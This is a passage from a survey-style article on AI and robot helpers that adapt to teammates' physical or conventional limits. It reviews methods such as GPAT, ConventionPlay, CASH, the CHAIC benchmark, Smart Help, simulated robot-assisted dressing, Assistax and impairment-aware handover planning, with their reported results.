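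None of the comparison agents was told the cooldowns, so the study does not measure an oracle gap. It also did not test whether the memory helps with another task. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a helper starts an episode with the memory it had at the end of an earlier one with the same partner. If it adapted faster than a helper without that memory, the memory would be at least partly reusable. A planner for the next task can directly use an explicit list of abilities, like the one that another group's helper infers in Overcooked, but only the network that produced the 128 memory values can use them.

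### Choosing between policies at every step

A helper can also keep several policies, each trained with a different team, and switch between them as it works. Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement*, call their version of this GPAT. Each policy *i* comes with a value function *Qᵢ(s, a)*, which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following policy *i* afterwards. The helper takes the action with the highest estimate from any of its policies:

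chosen action = argmaxₐ maxᵢ *Qᵢ(s, a)*

This rule is called generalised policy improvement. When tasks differ only in their reward, it does at least as well as every policy in the library. This guarantee does not hold with a new teammate, because each estimate is based on the old teammate still being there and doing its usual share.

Nigam and colleagues reduce the problem by estimating each policy's value from the helper's own contribution instead of the team's reward:

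difference reward = team reward − average team reward if the helper had acted at random

Suppose a team earns 1 point for any object collected. If the teammate picks one up, the team would have earned the point whatever the helper did, so the helper's difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If the helper picks one up with an action that a random choice would select one time in four, its difference reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

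One state from their foraging game illustrates the effect. The helper has one policy for collecting red objects and another for orange ones, and its new teammate collects yellow. All the red objects are gone, so the helper should switch to orange. With values based on the team's reward, the red policy scores 0.719 and the orange policy 0.320, because the estimates are based on the old teammate collecting everything else. With difference rewards, the red policy scores 0.298 and the orange policy 0.564, so the helper switches.

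Nigam and colleagues tested GPAT in three simulated domains. In the foraging game, two agents collect three colours of object on an 8×8 grid. In the predator–prey game, three predators chase four prey on a 13×13 grid, and some prey take two predators to catch. The third domain is an Overcooked kitchen where the soup needs an onion and a tomato. The library held two policies, and the foraging tests varied how many of the library's skills were useful with the new teammate. The oracle had trained from scratch with the new team, so its advantage was practice, not a description of the teammate. The table gives each method's return as a percentage of the oracle's.

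| Test | GPAT | One policy trained with both earlier teams | Best single policy in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, half the skills useful | 95.9 | 74.2 | 79.6 |
| Foraging, all useful | 94.5 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| Foraging, none useful | 69.7 | 81.2 | 77.1 |
| Predator–prey | 86.5 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| Overcooked | 35.9 | 5.4 | 1.6 |

GPAT does well when the right behaviour combines skills the helper has already learned. In the third foraging test, the new teammate collected red and orange, leaving yellow, which neither policy had learned to collect. GPAT did worse than both alternatives in that test. In Overcooked, where the steps must happen in order, it far outperformed the alternatives but earned little more than a third of the oracle's return. The policy in the middle column is a weak stand-in for population training because it had encountered only two teams.

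GPAT also ran on two small wheeled robots playing the foraging game on a 12-foot-square floor, with motion-capture cameras tracking their positions. The helper collected the red and orange objects and its teammate collected the yellow ones, as intended. This was a demonstration, without a scored comparison.

These teammates all differ in what they prefer to collect, catch or cook, not in what they can do. The distinction may not matter for a forager that leaves red objects alone, because the helper should collect them whether the forager dislikes them or cannot pick them up. A hidden limit is different because GPAT chooses its action from the current state alone, so in the same state it takes the same action with every new teammate. Unlike Mon-Williams and colleagues' helper, it could not watch a partner and learn that the partner is slow.

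### What "capability-limited" means in ConventionPlay

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains helpers with "capability-limited" partners, where a capability is a convention the partner can follow rather than a physical ability. If a task has six possible meeting points, a partner with the capability set {2, 5} can coordinate only on the second or the fifth. It can physically move to all six, but its training limits which ones it can coordinate on.

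The population has two levels. Each first-level agent follows one fixed convention. Each second-level agent is adaptive and trains with first-level partners that follow a random selection of at least two, but not all, of the conventions. The helper trains with both levels. If some conventions earn more reward than others, the helper does best by testing whether its partner will follow it to a better one, and adopting the partner's convention if not. An ordinary population contains only partners with fixed conventions, so a helper trained on it learns to adopt its partner's convention, even when that leads to a poor solution.

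Sriraman and colleagues tested ConventionPlay in a repeated matching game, a simulated manufacturing job, and a task in which two agents meet at one of six landmarks. When conventions differed in value, they report gains of 10–50% with adaptive partners and losses of 0–5% with fixed ones. However, with fixed partners in one version of the manufacturing job, the better variant of ConventionPlay scored about 7 points below the best earlier method. The losses come from testing the partner: when the partner was committed to the worst option in the matching game, ConventionPlay took three to six steps to adopt that option, while most other methods took one to three.

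Coordination efficiency is the helper's return divided by the best return possible with that partner, which allows comparison across partners with different capability sets. In the matching game with eight options of different value, the better variant of ConventionPlay reached 81% with adaptive partners, against 39% for Fictitious Co-Play. With fixed partners, Fictitious Co-Play did better, reaching 95% against 86% for ConventionPlay.

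The method includes some partner modelling. During training, the network that estimates future reward must also predict which partner it is playing with. But the helper has no list of conventions to consult when it meets an unfamiliar partner.

The active test is the useful idea for physical limits. A helper can create a chance to see whether its partner can use a certain action, instead of waiting for a task that shows it. A failed test in the matching game loses a step or two of reward, but if two arms are holding a beam, a failed test could make them drop it.

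### Policies that receive capability values

If robots can report their capabilities, a policy does not have to infer them. *Generalization of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Policies via Awareness and Communication of Capabilities* (Howell, Rudolph and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this information helps on new teams. All the robots trained together on one shared policy, so this is not ad hoc teamwork. The study compared three kinds of policy. With awareness, each robot receives numbers for its own capabilities. With communication, the robots also pass those numbers to one another. The third kind receives only an identity label for each robot.

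In the first task, robots with different carrying capacities bring lumber and concrete to a building site until they fill a quota for each. In the second, robots with different sensing radii spread out to form a connected network with as little overlap as possible. Howell and colleagues trained each policy on five teams of four robots. They then tested it on 100 new combinations of the same robots, in teams of three to five, and on teams of entirely new robots.

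In the transport task, each robot needed to know only its own capabilities. Policies given capability values filled the quotas in fewer steps than policies given labels, and a simple network without communication was the fastest on new combinations of robots. Having robots communicate their capabilities made the teams slower. A robot in this task can see how much material the site still needs, so it does not have to know how much its teammates can carry.

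In the sensor network, robots that exchanged both observations and capabilities earned the highest average return on new combinations and on new robots, ahead of robots that exchanged only observations. The reward depends on the distance between two robots minus the sum of their radii, so a robot needs to know its neighbour's radius as well as its own to know where to stop. A robot with a radius of 0.3 should stand about 0.8 from a neighbour with a radius of 0.5, but only 0.5 from a neighbour with a radius of 0.2. When Howell and colleagues ran the policies on real robots, the teams that communicated formed their networks, while the robots with awareness alone kept setting off the testbed's collision safeguards.

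Labels failed because a new robot has no label from training. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) found the same advantage for capability values in a navigation task. On a robot model left out of training, a policy given numerical motion limits beat policies given robot types by 32.5–32.7% in success.

*CASH* (Fu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a policy with a memory can work out capability values for itself, which the experiments above do not show. It compared a recurrent policy without capability values, the same network with the values added to its input, and the paper's own design, in which a second network uses the values to set part of the policy's weights. The table gives success rates on unseen teams, some of whose capabilities lay outside the training range. QMIX and MAPPO are reinforcement learning algorithms.

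| Task and algorithm | No values, memory only | Values added to input | CASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting, QMIX | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Firefighting, MAPPO | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Mining, QMIX | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Mining, MAPPO | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The policy that relied on memory alone, without capability values, came last every time. However, the comparison put it at a disadvantage because it had to infer each robot's own capabilities as well as its teammates'. Results also varied a lot between training runs, especially in firefighting.

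The values do not help if the network uses them poorly. In a predator–prey task with simulated robots, the policy with the values added to its input averaged 61 points, the policy without them averaged 65, and CASH averaged 89. When a randomly chosen robot lost 75% of its sensing or capture radius halfway through the episode, CASH's score fell to 70 but remained the highest. CASH received the new value as soon as the radius changed, whereas Mon-Williams and colleagues' helper had to discover that its partner had changed.

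*One Policy, Many Bodies* (Cao, An and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest measure of how much it helps to know a partner's capabilities. Cao and colleagues trained simulated humanoids of different builds on a physically coupled task, carrying a table together. Each agent received a description of its own body and its teammates' bodies, including height, limb proportions, mass, joint strength and which joints can move. Cao and colleagues then retrained the policy without the descriptions of teammates, though each agent still had its own description and could observe how its teammates moved.

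When agents weren't given their teammates' body descriptions, average success over teams of two, four and eight fell from 93.0% to 89.4% with bodies from training, and from 89.8% to 85.2% with new ones. With no body descriptions at all, the rates were 80.5% and 76.5%, so most of the benefit came from each agent's knowledge of its own body. This is the best evidence here that a helper can manage without being told its partner's limits. But the carrying was less precise. With familiar bodies, the table ended up an average of 0.86 metres from its target, compared with 0.38 metres when the agents had their teammates' descriptions. Every agent also ran the same policy, so a partner's movements were easier to interpret than a stranger's would be.

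## Helping a simulated person who cannot reach, lift or pass

A household robot would have to learn a person's limits through its own camera while also working out what the person wants. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CHAIC, a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for this situation. A simulated person with a physical limit collects objects and takes them to a goal location, and a helper has to find out which objects the person wants and what the person finds hard to do.

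### Four constrained partners and eight tasks

Each partner has a reaching range and a strength. The child is 1.2 metres tall and can reach up to 1.5 metres from the floor. The wheelchair user can reach from 0.25 to 1.5 metres and cannot get past obstacles such as a couch. The bicycle agent walks slowly with a bike, has to park it before picking anything up, and is accompanied by a small child who may run away. The frail agent has a strength of 100, against the helper's 600, and has to move furniture weighing between 50 and 900.

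| Task | Partner | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Healthy | None |
| High target | Child | Target objects in high places, some of them fragile |
| High container | Child | Containers in high places |
| High goal location | Child | Objects must go somewhere high |
| Low target | Wheelchair user | Target objects on the ground |
| Obstacle | Wheelchair user | Obstacles between most rooms |
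| Shopping | Bicycle agent | Slow movement, and a child who runs away |
| Moving house | Frail agent | Heavy furniture, which two agents can lift together |

An action beyond a partner's limit may still succeed, with probability

exp(−δ/α) / β

where δ is the amount by which the action exceeds the limit, and α and β are constants. If an action exceeds two limits, the two probabilities are multiplied together. Du and colleagues do not give values for α and β, so suppose that α is 0.2 metres and β is 2. The child then has a 50% chance with an object just above 1.5 metres, about 18% at 1.7 metres and 7% at 1.9 metres.

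The indoor tasks take place in homes with six to eight rooms and about ten target objects. Most targets belong to one category, such as fruit, but one comes from outside it, so even a helper that guesses the category correctly will not know the whole list. An agent can hold two things at once. One of them can be a container with three objects inside, which lets the agent carry four objects in addition to the container.

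The helper receives a colour image and a depth image from its own viewpoint, and is told its position and what it is holding. An earlier version of CHAIC also gave it the partner's full action history. Du and colleagues removed this after conference reviewers objected that a real helper would not have it.

### How a failed attempt reveals a limit

Partners in CHAIC never fail at an action within their limits. If the child tries to pick up an orange and fails, the orange must be too high or too heavy for her, and if she has already lifted a similar orange from a low table, the cause must be the height. The helper learns less from a success, because the child would get an orange at 1.7 metres about one time in five by luck. This differs from the grid of open and closed cells described earlier, where walking across a cell once proved that it was open.

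The helper also has to recognise the failure on camera. Du and colleagues trained a video model on 3,000 short clips to sort the partner's behaviour into six classes, including successful and failed pick-ups. It classified 86% of the validation clips correctly. Suppose, as a simplification, that it labels each pick-up correctly 86% of the time, and that the helper starts out 50% confident that a shelf at 1.7 metres is beyond the child's reach. One attempt labelled as a failure raises that confidence to about 84%, and a second raises it to 96% if the labelling errors are independent.

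The main helper in CHAIC combines the video model with GPT-4, a large language model made by OpenAI, instead of calculating such probabilities. One part of the system detects objects and records them on a map, and another matches each recognised action to the object nearest the partner. The system then writes out what the partner did, whether it worked, and the position and height of every object on the map. GPT-4 uses this text to pick the next step from a list, such as fetching a certain apple or following the partner. In an example from the conference slides, *Human-AI Cooperation* (2024), the system recognises that a girl has failed to pick up an orange. GPT-4 infers that she wants fruit and that the helper should get the orange for her, so her failure is evidence of both her goal and her physical limit.

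The helper sees failed actions only because the partner tries things it cannot do. CHAIC's partners follow handwritten rules that send them to the nearest useful object, and the published rules don't account for whether they can reach it. Someone who has used a wheelchair for years would probably not keep grasping at a shelf they know is too high. A helper would then see only that the person didn't reach for the shelf, which is much weaker evidence of a physical limit than a failed attempt.

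The language model is sometimes given the partner's limits. The example prompt for the shopping task states that the partner moves slowly and needs both hands to move the bike. It also states that the partner is collecting things of the same kind.

### Transport rates and goal inference

Du and colleagues tested four helpers on 12 new episodes of each task. One acted at random, one followed handwritten rules, one was the GPT-4 helper described above, and one gave camera images directly to GPT-4o, a model that accepts pictures. The tests ran between 28 May and 5 June 2024, so the scores come from models that are now more than two years old.

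The transport rate is the share of target objects that the partner and helper delivered between them. Goal-inference accuracy is the share of the helper's deliveries that were objects the partner wanted.

| Task | Rate: no helper | Rate: best helper | Rate: oracle | Accuracy: GPT-4 helper | Accuracy: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| High target | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
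| High container | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| High goal location | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Low target | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Obstacle | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Shopping | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Moving house | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.76 | – | – |

The GPT-4 helper did best in six of the eight tasks. The rule-based helper narrowly beat it in the obstacle task, as did the GPT-4o helper in the moving-house task. Some of the gains are uncertain because there were few episodes. With a high goal location, for example, the improvement from 0.28 to 0.36 is not much larger than the combined standard error of the two figures.

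Accuracy was low. In the task with no constraint, one in four objects that the GPT-4 helper delivered was correct, and the random helper did almost as well, at 0.24. Even the oracle, which knew the targets, scored only 0.82 to 0.91, so something besides inference errors must also lower accuracy.

The rule-based helper is a useful comparison because it picks targets at random from all the available objects, without trying to infer anything about its partner. Its transport rate was within 0.04 of the GPT-4 helper's in every task except shopping, where it trailed by 0.09. The GPT-4 helper's average advantage over the eight tasks was only 0.03. In the moving-house task, even the random helper raised the rate from 0.17 to 0.48, apparently because having a second, stronger agent matters more there than understanding the partner.

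### What the gap to this oracle measures

CHAIC's oracle follows the same rules as the rule-based helper and receives the partner's true goal, the correct label for every object it sees, and the task's progress. The paper does not list the partner's physical limits among these inputs, although the slides describe the oracle as knowing everything. Either way, its lead over the other helpers reflects their errors in recognising objects and inferring the goal, as well as any errors about physical limits. Measuring the effect of errors about physical limits alone requires an oracle like the one Ye and colleagues use, which differs from the helper only in knowing the true limits.

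The task with no constraint shows how much errors other than misjudging the partner's limits matter. The partner has no limits in that task, yet the oracle still beat the best helper by 0.12. The oracle's lead was about the same in the high-target task (0.11) and the low-target task (0.12).

The lead grew to 0.20 with high containers and 0.25 with a high goal location. This increase could come from the helper's larger share of the work rather than from misjudged limits. When the child struggles to put objects in the goal location, the helper has to deliver more of them. The oracle made 73% of the team's deliveries in the high-goal task, compared with 51% when the partner was healthy. A helper that carries the wrong objects therefore hurts the team more, even if it knows what the child can reach.

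### Helpers that worked alone or got in the way

Working alone in the obstacle task, the wheelchair user delivered only 7% of the targets. A sensible helper would clear the obstacles first so that both could work. Du and colleagues found that helpers based on language models often carried objects themselves instead, leaving their partner stuck.

The division of labour fits this account. The GPT-4 helper made 45% of its team's deliveries, while the rule-based helper made 19% and the oracle 38%. Multiplying the partner's remaining share by each team's transport rate gives a rough estimate of what the wheelchair user delivered: 23% of all targets with the GPT-4 helper, 36% with the rule-based helper and 37% with the oracle. The GPT-4 helper delivered more than the rule-based one, but its partner delivered so much less that the team transported slightly fewer targets overall.

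By contrast, when the GPT-4o helper could not tell what its partner wanted, it followed the partner around, delivered nothing and sometimes blocked the way. When the goal location was high, its team delivered 26% of the targets, less than the child delivered alone.

Both language-model helpers also made ordinary planning mistakes. They walked to distant objects when identical ones were nearby, and underestimated how long it would take to reach the goal location. In the shopping task, the small child was away from the bicycle agent 38% of the time with the GPT-4 helper and 39% with the GPT-4o helper, compared with 30% for the rule-based helper and 17% for the oracle.

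Du and colleagues give two reasons why the video model's 86% accuracy did not lead to better goal inference. During a task, the helper often sees its partner from far away or behind furniture, but the training set left out clips in which the partner was mostly hidden. The language model was also poor at deciding when to watch its partner and when to do its own work.

Newer models might avoid many of these mistakes, but the *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (CHAIC) project page lists only the original helpers, with no scores for newer ones. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, as the controllers of a simulated household robot. The benchmark covers social skills such as remembering a preference or keeping a secret, and the paper cites CHAIC as the existing test of help adapted to a partner's constraints. The models generally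 remembered well but had more trouble reasoning about what a resident had seen or heard.

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) separated some of the abilities that CHAIC tests together. A robot and a simulated human, each controlled by its own language model, shared household jobs. The researchers took descriptions of the partner's activity directly from the simulator, which removed recognition errors. Letting the agents see what their partner was doing when both were in the same room reduced wasted effort with all four models tested. Asking a model to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. The study did not give the partner any hidden physical limits.

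### When the partner goes out of view

A helper gets little done if it follows its partner everywhere, but it loses sight of the partner if it leaves to work elsewhere. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a helper, PIP, trained to keep estimating where its partner is and what the partner is doing. The main test is a cooking game in which each agent sees only a 7×7 window of the grid around itself.

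PIP has a separate memory for its beliefs about the partner. One output predicts the partner's location, now and at several future moments. Its training targets account for how far the partner could have walked since the helper last saw it. After three steps, for example, the partner can be at most three cells from where it was last seen. Two other outputs predict the partner's next few actions and its longer-term tendencies. The true locations and actions are available during training, but afterwards the helper has only its own observations.

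Yang and colleagues tested PIP with 12 unfamiliar partners in each of four kitchens. It scored 249.0 in the open kitchen, against 165.5 for the best earlier method, and 125.8 against 77.3 in a ring-shaped one. It had no clear lead in a kitchen that forces the two agents to rely on each other (25.4 against 24.0, with large standard errors). Part of the improvement came from a better way of generating training partners, which alone raised the open-kitchen score from 163.3 to 181.6. Adding the beliefs raised it to 249.0. When the researchers blocked the beliefs from reaching the part of the network that chooses actions, scores fell most with the partners that spent the most time out of view. Sixty-six people also each played with PIP and two earlier agents, and PIP had the highest average score and the most first-place rankings.

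The partners in these tests have different habits but the same physical abilities. PIP predicts what a hidden partner will try, not whether the attempt will succeed. If the child fails to reach a shelf while the helper is in another room, the helper won't know about the failure unless it later notices that the object is still there.

### Estimating reach and strength in Smart Help

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Help*, trained a helper to estimate its partner's physical abilities as numbers, whereas CHAIC's language-model helper never estimates a number for how high its partner can reach. The training took place in simulated kitchens, where the partner makes breakfast, makes coffee or tidies up. Six numbers between 0 and 1 describe the greatest height the partner can reach, the greatest weight it can lift, and its ability to open things, close them, switch them on and switch them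 off.

A potato weighs 0.18 on this scale and a loaf of bread 0.7, so a partner with a lifting limit of 0.5 can pick up the potato but not the bread. For the other four abilities, a value below 0.5 normally means the partner fails. According to the supplement to *Smart Help* (2024), each partner has at most one limitation, and in the tests that limitation is as severe as the range allows. A partner with weak arms, for example, has a lifting limit of 0.1 and cannot pick up even the potato. The tests therefore do not require the helper to make fine distinctions or to identify two limits at once.

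The helper receives a list of the visible objects with their heights and weights, so it does not have to interpret images. It also receives its partner's last attempted action and whether it worked. One network learned to predict the partner's goal and six abilities from five moments of observation, using about 60,000 recorded examples labeled with the correct answers. It identified the goal correctly 83.6% of the time. A second network then learned to help, using the first network's internal features instead of the six predicted abilities. The finished helper therefore has no readable list of abilities that a different planner could use.

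Cao, Wang and colleagues argue that unnecessary help can damage a person's self-esteem, so their reward discourages the helper from taking over. The helper earns 20 points for completing one of its partner's goals but loses 30 if the partner could have done it alone. In one example, the partner can do everything except open the microwave. A helper trained without the penalty opens the door and later switches the microwave off as well, while one trained with the penalty only opens the door.

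In kitchens the helper had not seen before, the full version completed 48.3% of tasks. A planner given the partner's true goal, but not the partner's abilities, completed 59.3%, so its lead does not measure how much misjudging those abilities lowers success. A more relevant comparison gave mixed evidence that estimating abilities helped. Removing the capability features from an earlier version of the helper lowered its success rate from 41.9% to 37.4%, but the version without them also finished slightly faster on average and earned more reward.

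Cao, Wang and colleagues also report a score for how much of the help was necessary, which the penalty raised from 0.455 to 0.498. The higher figure is hard to interpret because, under the published formula, the score can never exceed the success rate, which was 0.483.

Du and colleagues adapted Smart Help to CHAIC and gave it the partner's true actions and whether each one succeeded. After training, its network predicted the partner's goal with 93% accuracy and the partner's physical limits with a mean squared error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a typical error of about 0.14. But in five of the eight tasks, the team delivered less than the partner did alone. With high containers, for example, the transport rate fell from 0.38 to 0.26. The network that chose the helper's actions had trained for only 10,000 steps per task, because the simulator took about a day to generate that much experience.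 The poor results therefore probably come from too little training in how to help rather than from bad estimates of what the partner could do.

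## Assistive robots and people with limited movement

A robot that dresses someone or hands them a cup has to accommodate a person's physical limits at much closer range than the household helpers in CHAIC and Smart Help do. A few degrees of elbow movement can determine whether an arm gets into a sleeve. Some researchers train the robot with simulated people whose impairments vary, and leave it to react. Others give it an explicit description of the person's limits and have it plan around them.

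### Dressing a simulated person with a weak or stiff arm

In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot that pulls the sleeve of a hospital gown onto a person's arm while the person pushes the arm in. Separate neural networks control the robot and the person, and the networks train together on a shared reward. The reward rises as the arm moves into the sleeve and falls if the cloth stretches or something presses hard on the person. An attempt succeeds if the arm gets far enough into the sleeve within six seconds.

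The person can have one of three impairments:

- involuntary movement, a random error in the arm's target position of up to 15% of each joint's range;
- a restricted elbow, anywhere from free movement to a single fixed angle;
- muscle weakness, which multiplies the arm's maximum torque (turning force) by a factor between 0.1 and 0.6.

Clegg and colleagues left out a strength factor of zero because the robot does not lift the arm, so the person needs some strength. They also left out factors above 0.6 because someone with 60% of normal strength can still raise an arm easily, and including stronger people would have given the networks less training on real weakness.

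The person's network receives the severity of the impairment as an input, but the robot's does not. The robot has the positions of the person's joints, the forces on its gripper and the readings of six capacitive sensors, which detect a body through cloth from up to 15 centimetres away. Clegg and colleagues write that the robot must infer the person's capability from these. Its network has no memory, so it cannot build up an estimate during an attempt. It can only react to the arm's current position, for example by lowering the sleeve if the arm hangs low. Each kind of impairment has its own trained pair of networks, so only the severity is hidden from the robot.

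A pair of networks trained without impairments succeeded every time when the simulated person was healthy or had involuntary movement, but only 53% of the time with muscle weakness and 57% with a restricted elbow. A pair trained on weakness succeeded 99% of the time. This improvement may not be entirely due to the robot, because the simulated person had also learned to use a weak arm. The study had no oracle, meaning a robot that was given the severity of the impairment, so it does not measure how much worse the robot did because it didn't know the severity.

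Clegg and colleagues then split each range of severity into three equal parts. For the elbow, the robot succeeded 95%, 99% and 95% of the time. The difficult cases were very stiff elbows fixed almost straight or fully bent. A straight arm puts the hand far from the body, where the robot has to catch it with the sleeve, and a bent arm forces the robot to make a tight turn without snagging the cloth. For weakness, success was clearly lowest in the weakest third, where the arm had 10% to about 27% of its normal strength. Clegg and colleagues suspect that training still favoured stronger people. Some of these arms may also have been too weak for any robot to dress without lifting them.

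Even successful dressing attempts were often rough. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the peak force on the person stayed below 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. The second column shows the results after extra training with a heavier penalty for force.

| Person being dressed (one arm) | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 9% | 95% |
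| Restricted elbow | 19% | 95% |
| Muscle weakness | 33% | 65% |

Clegg and colleagues had to add the heavy penalty in a second round of training, because when they applied it from the start, the robot learned to hold the gown just out of reach and never dressed anyone. Even after the extra training, the force exceeded 50 newtons in about a third of attempts with a weak arm.

In a physical test, a PR2 robot dressed another robot, which stood in for the person. It succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts with a straight arm and all 20 with a bent one, using gentle forces. But the stand-in only tried to hold a fixed pose while making involuntary movements, and involuntary movement was the one impairment that had needed no special training in simulation.

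### Unfamiliar partners in Assistax

Clegg and colleagues' robot always worked with the simulated person it had trained with. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for robots that meet unfamiliar partners. In its current version, a robot arm scratches a humanoid's itch, washes its arm, lifts its arm back onto a bed, feeds it or brushes its teeth.

Hinckeldey and colleagues build the partner population by training robots and humanoids together in pairs and keeping the humanoids, 630 for each task. The humanoids differ in their conventions, in physical limits such as tremor, weak joints and a restricted range of movement, and in their preferences about how fast the robot moves, how hard it presses and how often it makes contact. If one humanoid prefers a force of 1–2 newtons and another prefers 2–5, a robot that washes with 4 newtons earns the full force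 reward with the second and almost none with the first. Preferences account for half of the maximum reward in scratching and bathing, and about 29% in the other three tasks.

The main test is deliberately hard because the robot trains with only five partners, the ones that give the most weight to speed, and then works with the other 625. The coordination gap is the difference between its scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners. Hinckeldey and colleagues found a significant gap and, by scoring the preference rewards separately, traced almost all of it to preferences the robot had not encountered. The gap shrank considerably when the robot trained with more partners, or when the researchers drew the training and test partners at random from the same population.

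Hinckeldey and colleagues chose the five training partners by their preferences, so the test partners differed most in their preferences, and the results do not show that unfamiliar physical limits are easy to handle. A test of physical limits would instead leave a range of disability out of training, for instance by training only with partners whose elbows bend freely and testing with partners whose elbows do not. The tasks would also have to depend on what the partner can do. In an earlier version of Assistax, the humanoid contributed so little to lifting its own arm that the result depended mainly on the robot.

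The tested robot also has no memory, so it cannot learn about a partner during a task. It observes the humanoid's joint angles directly. The agents' observations also include the current preferences, as seven numbers. If the robot received these numbers in the main test, it did not have to work out what its partner wanted, and its difficulty was acting on preference values unlike those it had trained with.

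### Planning a handover around a known impairment

A planner can use a description of a person's limits without training on anyone like them. Lagomarsino and Tassi (2026), in *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments*, tested this in handovers from a mobile robot to a person. The robot does not infer the impairment. The experimenters give it a severity *w* for each joint in the person's arm, from 0 for full movement to 1 for complete impairment, and the planner narrows the joint's range accordingly. Leaving aside a correction for people who move further than expected, the upper limit becomes

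new limit = healthy limit − *w* × (healthy limit − starting angle − 10°)

and the lower limit moves up in the same way. Suppose a healthy elbow bends from 0° to 140° and the person starts with it at 30°. With a severity of 0.5, the planner allows 10° to 90°. With a severity of 1 it allows 20° to 40°, since even a fully impaired joint keeps a margin of 10° on each side. One oddity is that the range depends on the starting posture. If the same person started with the elbow at 90°, the upper limit for a severity of 0.5 would be 120° instead of 90°, though a stiff elbow would not really gain 30° that way.

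The planner then treats the robot and the person as a single chain of joints that meet at the object. Its first priority is to bring the hand and the object together within the limits of both the robot and the person. Its second is to minimize movement of the person's joints, especially the more severely impaired ones, which leaves more of the work to healthy joints. This calculation determines the handover point, which can change as the person moves. People who stop using an impaired arm can lose more of its function, a problem known as learned non-use, so Lagomarsino and Tassi do not simply bring the object to the person's hand.

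Ten healthy participants tested the method. In one condition, they sat in a chair with a rigid link blocking one wrist while the robot handed them an object three times with the impairment-aware planner and three times with an alternative. The alternative planner minimised hand displacement by choosing the closest point to the hand that avoided the armrest. This point was about as far forward as the impairment-aware planner's, but higher. In one recording with the alternative planner, the participant reached out too far and pulled back, apparently after misjudging where the robot would stop. With the impairment-aware planner, the same participant extended the arm slightly and did not move the wrist.

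Minimising hand displacement significantly increased participants' peak elbow and shoulder bends and led to more wrist movement, especially in taller people, so the shortest path for the hand was not the easiest for the arm. Impairment-aware planning also reduced compensation, which Lagomarsino and Tassi measure as how far the working joints move from a comfortable posture.

In another condition, participants stood with one elbow locked. The alternative planner used a handover point that is comfortable for an unimpaired person, and participants twisted their trunks and raised their shoulders to reach it. They did this significantly less with impairment-aware planning, and in questionnaires they reported that it was less physically demanding and gave them more confidence.

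Both alternatives plan without information about the partner's capabilities, but they also fix the handover point in advance, whereas the new method adjusts it during the approach. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the adjustment and not from using information about the impairment. Running the new planner with every severity set to zero would have separated the two effects. Ye and colleagues do something similar by giving the same planner different information about the partner.

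### Where a robot could get the limits from

Lagomarsino and Tassi suggest that the severities could come from a clinic or from a model. *GRACE* (Liu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) starts from assessments that occupational therapists already use. The therapist watches the person do things like lifting objects onto a box or touching the back of the head, and scores each movement. GRACE uses these scores to predict the person's functional range of motion, which is the set of arm postures they can reach without help. One network compresses the scores into four numbers. A second network takes those numbers and a possible posture, described by three shoulder angles and one elbow angle, and predicts whether the person can reach that posture.

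The training data came from 11 people aged 20 to 30 without mobility limitations. Each tried four conditions, one without restraint and three with elastic resistance bands pulling the arm towards the waist. One recording failed, which left 43 combinations of person and condition. GRACE predicted reachable postures for a person absent from its training data significantly better than a model that ignored the scores. It also outperformed that model when Liu and colleagues left one of the four conditions out of training.

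But GRACE could not distinguish between people in the same condition. When Liu and colleagues trained it on ten people in one condition and tested it on the eleventh, it did no better than the model that ignored the scores. The scores seem to reflect the general pattern of a limitation but not how it affects a particular person's arm, which a robot needs to know when a few centimetres matter.

Even so, a rough prediction was useful in handovers. Five of the participants put the bands on again, and a robot offered them a TV remote, a prescription bottle and a water bottle. Liu and colleagues compared GRACE, which had not been trained on the person being tested, with two fixed rules, which assumed that everyone could reach either 30 or 10 centimetres from their resting position. People grasped the object significantly more often with GRACE than with the 30-centimetre rule, and felt that they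 were using their own abilities more than with the 10-centimetre rule. In simulated care tasks, the researchers could also make GRACE more cautious by counting a posture as reachable only if the predicted probability was at least 95%. The tasks then succeeded more often, but the person had less to do.

A therapist's scores go out of date as someone recovers. In *Active Perception of Upper-Limb Functional Mobility through Human-Robot Handovers* (2026), Semeraro, Lagomarsino and colleagues had the robot estimate the severities itself. They use almost the same model of limits as Lagomarsino and Tassi, but measure from a reference posture instead of from wherever the person starts. The robot holds out a mug at a random position, and a camera system measures the person's joint angles once they have reached as far as they can. The robot keeps 50 candidate pairs of severities, one value for the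 shoulder and one for the elbow. For each pair, it calculates the posture a person with those severities would adopt, then gives more weight to the pairs whose predicted posture is close to the measured one. It stops when the estimate has been precise enough three times in a row, or after 25 handovers.

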